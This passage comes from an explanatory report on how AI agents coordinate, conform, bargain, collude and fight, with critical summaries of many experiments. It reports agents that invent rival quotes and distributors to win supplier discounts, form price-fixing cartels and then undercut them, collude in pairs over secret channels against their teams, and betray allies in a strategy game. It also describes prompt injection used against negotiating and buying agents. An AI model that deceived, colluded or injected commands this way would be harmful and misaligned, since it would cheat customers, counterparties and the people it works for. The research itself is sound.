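| 2 | Identical models that adjust their dispositions | Highest |
| 3 | Different models with fixed dispositions | In between |
| 4 | Different models that adjust their dispositions | High |
| 5 | The same as level 4, with factions | High, but lower than level 4 |

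When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the coin tosses of level 1 caused the least overload. When capacity was higher, levels 4 and 5 did best, causing almost no overload. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars should use simple, identical software if it has two charging stations, but should invest in varied models that learn if it has five.

Factions helped when the resource was scarce because they limited how many agents could move together. The seven agents usually split into groups of three, three and one. If all the agents in each group move together, the variance is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven move together. With more capacity, the factions did slightly worse than the level 4 agents. In a test with 15 agents, factions reduced overload by 12 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents, and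 raised it by 9 points when there was room for 67%.

Part of the crossover comes from unused capacity, so it overstates the benefit of sophistication. The level 1 agents aim to fill the resource exactly, so they still exceed it in about 36% of rounds when there is room for five. Demand from the factions stayed around three or four whatever the capacity was, which is too much for two places but fits easily into five. Seven agents that each decided by a fair coin flip would exceed a capacity of five in only 6% of rounds.

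"Intelligence" in the title refers to these added features, not to better reasoning. The factions formed through a program Johnson wrote, which tracked each agent's loyalty and let the agent defect to others with similar dispositions. Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form such groups by themselves.

Johnson also reports that some agents profited from the collective failure. In the design with factions, when the resource had room for only one agent, it overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that followed the forecast won 84% of the time. Holding back during an overload counted as a win, while getting the resource counted only in the 8.5% of rounds without one, so most of these wins must have come from holding back.

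### Facts that only one agent knows

An agent with different information could prevent a group from making a shared mistake. Psychologists use the hidden-profile task to study whether this happens. In this task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong answer, and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) describe four agents choosing where to evacuate people. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four agents know that both towns have supplies or shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that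 a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The group must combine these facts to see that North Hill is the best choice.

Ordinary conversation favours facts that everyone knows. Suppose each of four agents mentions a random 30% of what it knows. The group then has a 76% chance of hearing a fact that all four know, but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single agent knows. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups also discuss shared information much more than unique information, and often miss an answer that depends on the unique information.

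Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and ran 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in 65 tasks with 15 models, most of them from 2025. Groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. They also tested people on three of the tasks, who scored 38.5% in groups and 60.4% with full information. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% with full information, a larger gap than the human one.

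The problem was mainly getting the facts into the conversation. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on 18 tasks:

| How the group worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection, then the group decides | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent has to reveal all it knows at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

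These agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less reliable, and raised their score on the three original tasks only to 46.7%. Accuracy on those tasks peaked at 15 rounds of discussion and fell at 20, so more discussion did not solve the problem either. Discussion also helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. However, Li and colleagues tested these group sizes on only seven and five tasks, respectively.

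Forced disclosure is practical when each agent has only a few facts. An agent that has spent hours in a large codebase can't post everything it has seen, so it has to judge what the others are missing. The more successful groups were better at this. Their agents pointed out which facts were new to them and asked for more, while agents in weaker groups agreed on the obvious option before the missing facts came up.

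### An informant that lies

In hidden-profile tasks, agents give too little weight to what only one source knows. Anthropic also tested for the opposite error, giving a single source too much weight. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said, but Anthropic never told the agent that any source might be unreliable.

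Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports and ignored the contradictions. The other excluded a scout as soon as two others contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the second policy. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

### Why one dial for trust is not enough

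Anthropic argues that making gullible agents more sceptical would worsen the hidden-profile problem, because an agent that dismisses unconfirmed claims will also dismiss the decisive fact that only one colleague knows. Making agents more trusting eases that problem but makes them more gullible.

Suppose an agent hears 100 claims, each from a single source, and half of them are true. With one general setting for trust, it accepts true and false claims at the same rate. If it accepts 80% of them, it judges 40 true claims and 10 false ones correctly. If it accepts 20%, it judges 10 true claims and 40 false ones correctly. It gets 50 right either way, so changing the setting only changes which errors it makes.

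To do better, the agent needs information about each claim or its source. If a check of past reports clears 90% of the honest sources and catches 80% of the liars, the agent judges 45 true claims and 40 false ones correctly, or 85 in total. The content of a claim can help too. The lying scout contradicted the others, while the hidden facts about the dam and the fire were only new to them. An agent that treats an unconfirmed claim as if another agent had denied it will reject the hidden facts along with the lie.

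Li and colleagues tested dissent on three tasks by telling one agent in each group of four to disagree with the others. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Three tasks are too few to rank the two models reliably, especially since Gemini scored only 17% without dissent on the larger set of tasks. Still, the opposite effects are a good reason not to add a dissenting agent to every group.

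Reducing one error does not have to increase the other as models improve, since Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic thinks even its weaker models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not always evidence. The models do not reliably act on this unless prompted.

### Following a wrong majority

A group's opinion can sway agents even when they can see the right answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia based on the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s. When alone, the models always correctly answered simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third. When the prompt stated that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too. They did so more often when the group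 was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

How much people conform also depends on who is in the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that in one human version of Asch's test, conformity rose to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. Asch found that people conformed less when one other person in the group gave the correct answer.

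A related study concerns opinions, which have no correct answer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the earlier opinion experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of positions. They added a term for the model's own leaning, h, to the earlier formula for the probability of choosing A:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

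Suppose the majority force β is 2 and h, each agent's own leaning towards A, is 0.2. An agent then chooses A about 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 4% of the time if all the others choose B. A group that starts with nearly everyone on B will therefore tend to stay there, even though each member leans towards A. With β = 2, this happens as long as h is below about 0.27. If h is larger, the group moves to A.

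Over 60% of the pairs fell within the trap for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, but they could get stuck on either side of a question about gender and biological sex. In a group of 50 discussing that question, adding 35 agents that never changed their position switched the group to the other side, and it stayed there after those agents left. For some questions, fewer than five such agents would be enough.

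De Marzo and colleagues present this as a safety failure, but their evidence is narrower. They call a group "misaligned" when it holds the opposite view from the one it would reach if it started evenly divided. Some of the pairs were matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, and the agents carried out no harmful requests. Dolan writes that early interactions created the false majorities, but in the examples with the gender question, the researchers imposed a majority at the start or added stubborn agents. Evenly divided groups in those examples consistently followed the model's own leaning. The agents also had no memory, gave each other no reasons and did little or no reasoning before answering. An agent that can ask why the majority holds its view may be harder to sway.

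### Fifteen risks in small scenarios

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave agents realistic jobs instead of bare opinions. The team, led from the University of Notre Dame and including a researcher at Microsoft, staged 15 ways in which a group can fail. They range from following a majority to hiding messages and leaving unpopular work undone. These are some of the results:

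| Scenario | Failure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents check a popular but false news story | The final verdict is "true" | 6 of 10 runs |
| A senior clinician proposes a wrong treatment, and later agents read that the clinician is highly experienced | The team adopts the wrong treatment | 10 of 10 runs |
| The same, without the remark about experience | The team adopts the wrong treatment | 0 of 10 runs |
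| Three agents queue for cheap computing time | The first agent helps the third jump ahead of the second | 4 of 6 runs |
| One agent passes information about a map to another | The information is false | 72 of 128 reports |
| Three agents must each claim a task, and two tasks pay badly | A task remains unclaimed | 3 of 3 runs |

Sellers also kept prices high in 4 of 15 runs of a market scenario. Huang and colleagues report that warnings against such behaviour often failed when the rules still rewarded it.

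The clinical scenario is the clearest test of influence because only the remark about experience changed, while the patient, the evidence and the bad advice stayed the same. The prompt even included a note that authorities can be wrong. In another scenario, a moderator had to choose between two repairs for a faulty phone. When the majority disagreed with its initial view, the moderator changed its mind in three of four runs if the majority was right, and in all four if the majority was wrong. It apparently responded more to the number of supporters than to the quality of their evidence.

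The frequencies are a poor guide to real systems. Most conditions had between three and ten runs, and the researchers wrote the scenarios to make a particular failure possible. In the news test, seven of the ten agents judged stories largely by popularity, and the false story was the popular one. The auditor in the clinical team was instructed to check only for allergies, dangerous drug conflicts and dosing errors, so it had little scope to object. The count of false map reports includes any mismatch, whether deceptive or accidental.

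The models are also dated. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025), an earlier summary of the project, lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It says the expert agents in the news test were overruled "every single time", while the later paper records a wrong final verdict in six of ten runs.

### How far variety would help

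Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. This seriously limits the evidence about identical choices. Thirty agents that start at the same moment with the same prompt are an extreme case, quite unlike the agents on OpenAI's message board.

Slight similarity between agents matters more as groups grow. If 10,000 agents each make an independent choice with even odds, the share choosing one option typically differs from 50% by half a percentage point. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is only 0.01, the typical difference is five points, and adding more agents will barely reduce it. Anthropic expects many agents that face the same situation to act much more alike than people would. This is plausible, but Anthropic reports no human groups for comparison.

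Using models from different companies may not remove a shared tendency either. The larger models in Mori and Johnson's game came from three companies, and nearly all the models De Marzo and colleagues tested responded to majorities along the same curve, though some responded more strongly than others. Each group in De Marzo's study used a single model, so mixed groups might still be harder to sway.

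Varied contexts make agents less likely to repeat one another's errors, but they also create the conditions for a hidden profile, because more of the important facts are known to only one agent. The group benefits from such a fact only if that agent realises that the others don't know it and tells them, and they then act on it.

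## How agents bargain and collude

The agents in a hidden-profile task all want the same answer, so they lose nothing by sharing what they know. But in a sale, a buyer's agent that reveals how much its principal can afford may end up paying that much. Bargaining agents therefore have to decide what to reveal, what to ask for and when to walk away. A deal that suits both agents can still harm people who had no part in it.

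### The parts of a bargain

Suppose a seller would rather keep a used bicycle than take less than $40 for it, and a buyer would rather go without than pay more than $80. These limits are their walk-away values. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal. At $45 the seller gains $5 and the buyer gains $35, and at $75 the gains are reversed. The total gain is $40 at any price, so the price only determines how they split it.

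The Nash solution, which split the computer time in the earlier example, picks the price p that maximises the product of the two gains:

(p − 40) × (80 − p)

The product of the two parties' gains is 175 at $45, 400 at $60 and 175 at $75, so the Nash price is $60. Nash proved that choosing the deal with the largest product is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other deal would give one party more without giving the other less, parties in identical positions are treated identically, the result does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and removing an option that would not have been chosen does not change the result.

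If a second buyer offers the seller $56, the seller's walk-away value rises to $56 and the Nash price to $68, although neither the bicycle nor the first buyer has changed. If the second buyer offers $85, no price suits both the seller and the first buyer, so they should not make a deal, and an agent that closes every negotiation is therefore not necessarily a good negotiator.

Walk-away values are usually private, which gives each side a reason to misstate them. A seller that invents a $56 offer gets the same $68 as one that really has it, provided the buyer believes the claim. But if the seller insists that it can't go below $65 and the buyer that it can't go above $55, they lose a deal worth $40 between them. When the alternative to a deal is a fight, as it is for agents that end a conflict by agreeing on a truce or a tournament, each side's walk-away value depends on how it expects the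 fight to go.

When a contract has several terms, negotiators can increase the total value as well as divide it. Suppose a landlord can gain up to 8 points from the length of a lease and 2 from the moving date, while the tenant can gain up to 2 from the length and 8 from the date. If they meet halfway on both terms, each gets 5 points. If the landlord chooses the length and the tenant chooses the date, each gets 8. Negotiation researchers call increasing the total "creating value" and securing a share of it "claiming value".

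Bargaining through an AI agent adds another difficulty, because the agent may not respect its principal's walk-away value. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

### First numbers and false alternatives

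In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

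Much of the haggling was conventional. One agent revealed its limit to every seller by announcing that it had up to $100 for a bicycle. A seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike that needed repair, the buyer's agent pointed to the faults and offered $55, and they settled on $65.

Opening prices may have influenced final prices too, an effect known as anchoring. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with different models, so the same object could sell more than once. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. An agent running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. A single pair of sales is too little evidence to separate the effect of the opening price from that of having several interested buyers.

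Agents also lie about their alternatives. The clearest cases come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. According to the unofficial site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had been buying from competitors. It also cited rival quotes for crisps that appear nowhere in the simulation's data. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 told the same kind of lie, inventing a distributor with lower prices. Like the seller's invented $56 offer, an invented distributor makes the agent seem to have a better walk-away value.

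### Warmth, dominance and failed deals

The largest test of bargaining styles was a competition in February 2025. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent faced every other agent twice in each of several scenarios, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The agents held 180,098 negotiations in total.

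A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own needs. Warm agents did better on average because they reached agreement more often. In the contract negotiations, they earned fewer points than cold agents when they reached a deal. Suppose a warm agent earns 50 points per deal and closes 80% of its negotiations, while a cold one earns 60 points per deal and closes 60%. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the cold one 36.

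Dominant agents reached deals less often but got better terms when they did. In the chair sale, where price was the only issue, they still did better overall when failed negotiations were counted. In the contract negotiations, dominance did not help agents create value.

Vaccaro and colleagues stress that some successful tactics have no human equivalent. An earlier version of their paper, based on about 120,000 of the negotiations, describes an agent that used prompt injection, planting commands in its messages for the opposing model to obey. Its opponents revealed what they were prepared to offer, and the agent then rejected anything worse. No other agent claimed more value, but opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. The agent with the best combined results worked through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before negotiating and took precautions against leaking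 them. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

These results are associations, because participants chose how warm or dominant to make their agents, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The tournament also used only one model. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. In the bicycle sale, for example, a party with a bad enough walk-away value would put up with rudeness.

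### Promises that nobody enforces

Many bargains consist of promises about the future, which O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Cooperate to Compete* using a board game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent. They can promise anything, such as not to attack or to share information, and no rule makes them keep their word. A player can also send troops to an opponent, which is a more convincing offer than a promise because the troops arrive at once.

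In one game, the Yellow agent hid from Blue that their objectives clashed, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance to get Blue's support, and won on turn 17 by betraying Blue.

Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with AI players only. They compared the people with a mixture of six models and with the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

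| | People | Mixed AI players | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People haggled more and gave away less. The paper's abstract also calls them significantly less reliable than AI players, but its results support this only for the comparison with Gemini. The difference between 65.4% and 70.2% could easily be chance. (The introduction also gives a lower figure for people's deal rate, 73.5%.)

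An agent can keep its agreements and still be deceptive, for example by hiding why it wants a deal. Gemini kept the most agreements, but judging by the reasoning the models wrote before sending their messages, it was deceptive in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mixed players.

O'Neill and colleagues next changed the instructions of one player at a time, using 162 starting positions. Players that could not negotiate won 12.3% of games, compared with 22.2% for players with the usual instructions. Telling a player to bargain more aggressively raised its share to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. The deceivers kept 62% of their agreements instead of 71%. They probably succeeded partly because each game stands alone, so a player that betrays an ally on the winning turn never has to deal with that ally again.

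Aggression seems to have had different effects across these experiments. In the negotiation competition, aggressive agents closed fewer deals. In the board game, aggressive players still closed 95% of their negotiations, because the other models agreed to almost anything. In Project Deal, aggression made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices their owners had set, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The most likely explanation is that hard bargaining works when the other side rarely walks away. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same games. The statistical agents gained the most, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

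### Taking the first offer

The second buyer in the bicycle example strengthened the seller's position. An agent can benefit from such alternatives only if it looks for them, and in 2025 many agents barely looked.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. The customers wanted, for example, particular Mexican dishes from a restaurant with live music. A customer's benefit from a purchase was

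benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If a meal is worth $40 to a customer and costs $18, the benefit is $22. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the customer is $18 worse off.

When a search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

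The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues note that businesses in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by lowering prices or improving what they sell. Accepting the first good offer saves time, as it might for a person ordering lunch, but an agent that never compares offers doesn't learn what its alternatives are and can't use them to bargain for better terms.

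### When one side has the better model

In two of the four Project Deal markets, each employee's agent ran on either Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are roughly 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

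A price difference only transfers money between buyer and seller. The additional deals are harder to judge. Some may have been trades that a weaker agent would have missed, which benefit both sides, but others may have taken a trading partner from somebody else.

Stanford HAI reports a smaller effect in retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. The size of the effect presumably depends on the gap in ability between the models and how negotiable the price is. Weaker models are also easier to cheat. In Magentic Marketplace, some businesses put fake awards, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands (prompt injection) in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but prompt injection often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models to the dishonest business.

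People may not notice that they have the weaker agent. The Project Deal employees rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. But when the 28 employees who had used each model once ranked their results, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This sample is too small to tell whether employees were unaware of the difference or moderately aware of it. The prices are better evidence than the survey, so stronger agents seem to gain at the expense of people with weaker ones, at least when the deal is mostly about price.

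### Why a cartel holds or collapses

Sellers can earn more by agreeing not to undercut one another than by competing on bargaining skill. Buyers then pay higher prices. Whether the agreement lasts depends on what each seller would gain by breaking it.

Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them the same to supply, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all three charge the same high price, they make a combined profit of $120 a day, or $40 each. A seller that charges one cent less takes nearly the whole $120 that day. The next day, the others retaliate by permanently cutting their prices to cost, and from then on nobody makes a profit.

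How tempting this is depends on δ, the weight a seller puts on the next period. If δ is 0.9, a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today. The weight is lower if the seller is impatient or if the market might close. With n sellers and a total profit of π per period, keeping the agreement is worth

(π / n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)]

Undercutting is worth π once and nothing afterwards. A seller therefore has no reason to undercut if

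π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The weight δ has to be at least 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. In the example, a seller with δ = 0.5 values the agreement at $80 and will break it to earn $120, while a seller with δ = 0.8 values it at $200 and will keep it. Larger cartels are less stable because each member's share shrinks while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

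Automated sellers can meet this condition easily. If they can change prices every day and the interest rate is 10% a year, δ is about 0.9997, which in theory is enough for a cartel of more than 3,000 members. Impatience will therefore rarely stop them from colluding, but a cartel can still fail if its members can't see one another's prices or if the market has a known last day. Nobody can punish undercutting on the last day, so in theory every member will undercut then. That leaves them no reason to hold back the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. In experiments, however, people often cooperate until close to the end.

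The same condition supports any price from cost up to the most profitable one, so the sellers also have to bargain over which price to charge. Exchanging a few messages makes this much easier.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists worried about pricing software before language models could set prices. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which simple programs set prices in a simulated market and learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, but after a very large number of rounds they charged more than competitive prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level. Cartel theory predicts this pattern of punishment and return.

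In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that agents running on GPT-4 also reached high prices, and in far fewer rounds. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went, although no version told them to collude. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

Anthropic's pricing game used newer models and larger groups. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, resold it and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on explicit minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices through the public listings.

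### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines in the same place. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, and each aims to finish the simulated year with as much money as possible. Claude World reports that in early 2026, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism notes that the shared location otherwise tends to produce price wars.

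Later models have not followed a steady trend. Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed such conduct on business training and on training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors. Then, in an Arena match between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price collusion. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in separate simulations Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap that large would still arise about one time in ten.

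In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). All three bought drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

This is the undercutting that the theory describes. Suppose customers buy 90 drinks a day. At the agreed price, each seller sells 30 and earns 65 cents on each, or $19.50. At $2.14, Sol earns only 64 cents on each, but it makes $57.60 if every customer buys from it. Sol had also told the others that they would all sell out within a couple of days. If so, they had little time to retaliate.

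TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. One match is too little to show whether breaking agreements helps an agent make more money.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices soon after learning that they would compete on the same street. They knew that they were dealing with other AI agents and that only their final balance counted. These matches are good evidence that current models will fix prices when they are guided mainly by an instruction to make money, but weaker evidence about a company's pricing agent that has been told to obey competition law.

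### When matching prices is collusion

Anthropic describes the agents in its pricing game as colluding even without a private channel, because they matched prices to the penny. But sellers' prices match in a perfectly competitive market as well as in a cartel. If the wholesale price is $10 and customers always choose the cheapest seller, fierce competition could leave four sellers all charging $10.01. If they all charged $18, they probably wouldn't be competing fiercely. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, the profits or the number of runs, so its result without the channel could reflect either collusion or competition.

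Agents can all charge the same high price without having agreed on it, though customers pay the same either way. Agents running on the same model may each work out the same markup without considering how the others will react, just as 18 agents chose the same name for a branch. Prices can also stay high through inertia, as in the simulated Nepalese town, where owners hardly ever changed them.

The most informative test is to cut one seller's price and observe how the others respond. Competing sellers match the cut and keep their prices low to retain customers, while colluding sellers punish the cut and later return to the high price, as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did. Matching alone doesn't distinguish the two, because a cartel can also enforce its price by matching every cut at once, so that undercutting gains a seller nothing. Researchers could also hide the public listings.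 If prices then fell, the agents had been using the listings to keep them high. Testing a mixture of different models would show how much of the matching came from shared habits, and the agents' written reasoning might reveal whether they avoided a profitable cut for fear of retaliation.

In the United States and the European Union, illegal price-fixing generally requires an agreement or some form of contact that serves the same purpose. Firms that independently follow one another's prices usually do nothing illegal. By that standard, the agents that negotiated minimum prices in a private channel behaved like a cartel. Agents that sustained the same prices by watching a listings board would harm customers just as much, but they might not be breaking the law.

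### Collusion inside a team

A few agents on a team can also collude to serve their own interests at the team's expense. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on team tasks such as scheduling meetings, dividing software work and transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents a secret channel and measured who benefited.

The measure is based on regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the others could have earned 0.3 more each and the pair 0.1 more each, the pair's advantage is 0.2. A separate language model read the conversations and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

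| Change after adding a secret channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to. The count of 11 in 19 is weak support for this, because 11 or more models would show a rise about one time in three if the channel had no effect and advantages rose or fell at random. The private messages could also be innocent. In one, an agent claimed the job of copying posters and suggested that its partner take a different task so that they wouldn't duplicate work. Two agents with an extra channel may simply coordinate better than the rest, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of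 more communication. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone could read would help to separate the two effects.

The results are clearer for agents instructed to collude, and show that intending to collude is not enough to succeed. Some pairs wrote messages planning to collude but then chose actions that didn't favour the pair, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while groups of ordinary departments often had too few options to do so.

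Persuasion helped the colluders most consistently when they presented bad choices to the others as helpful suggestions. Claiming authority or calling in favours could backfire. In the worst cases, the colluders' own regret rose to more than two and a half times its previous level because they had both gone for the same attractive task and got in each other's way.

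## How conflicts between agents start, escalate and end

Unlike collusion, fighting usually leaves the agents involved worse off, because they spend time and computation on attack and defence and may damage the thing they both want. If the two sides could foresee how a fight would end, they could agree on that result at the start and avoid these losses. Fights between capable agents are therefore puzzling, for the same reason that wars between states are.

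*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that most explanations of war give reasons why a side might expect to gain from fighting, but don't explain why the two sides failed to find a deal that both would have preferred.

### Deals that are better than fighting

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, which they can split in any proportion. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, and the fight costs each side 0.1. On average, fighting gives A

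0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5

and gives B 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 0.7. Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than fighting for both.

More generally, let p be A's chance of winning and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs. Both prefer a deal that gives A a share x if

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

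The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. The range shifts when one side is stronger, but it still exists. If A's chance of winning were 90%, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would still do better by accepting a small share than by fighting. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling. If they dislike it, the range is wider.

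### Why the parties miss them

Fearon's first reason is private information. Suppose B has a hidden advantage and puts its own chance of winning at 65%, while A still puts it at 40%. B now expects 0.55 from a fight and A expects 0.5. Together they want 1.05 of a prize worth 1, so no deal satisfies both.

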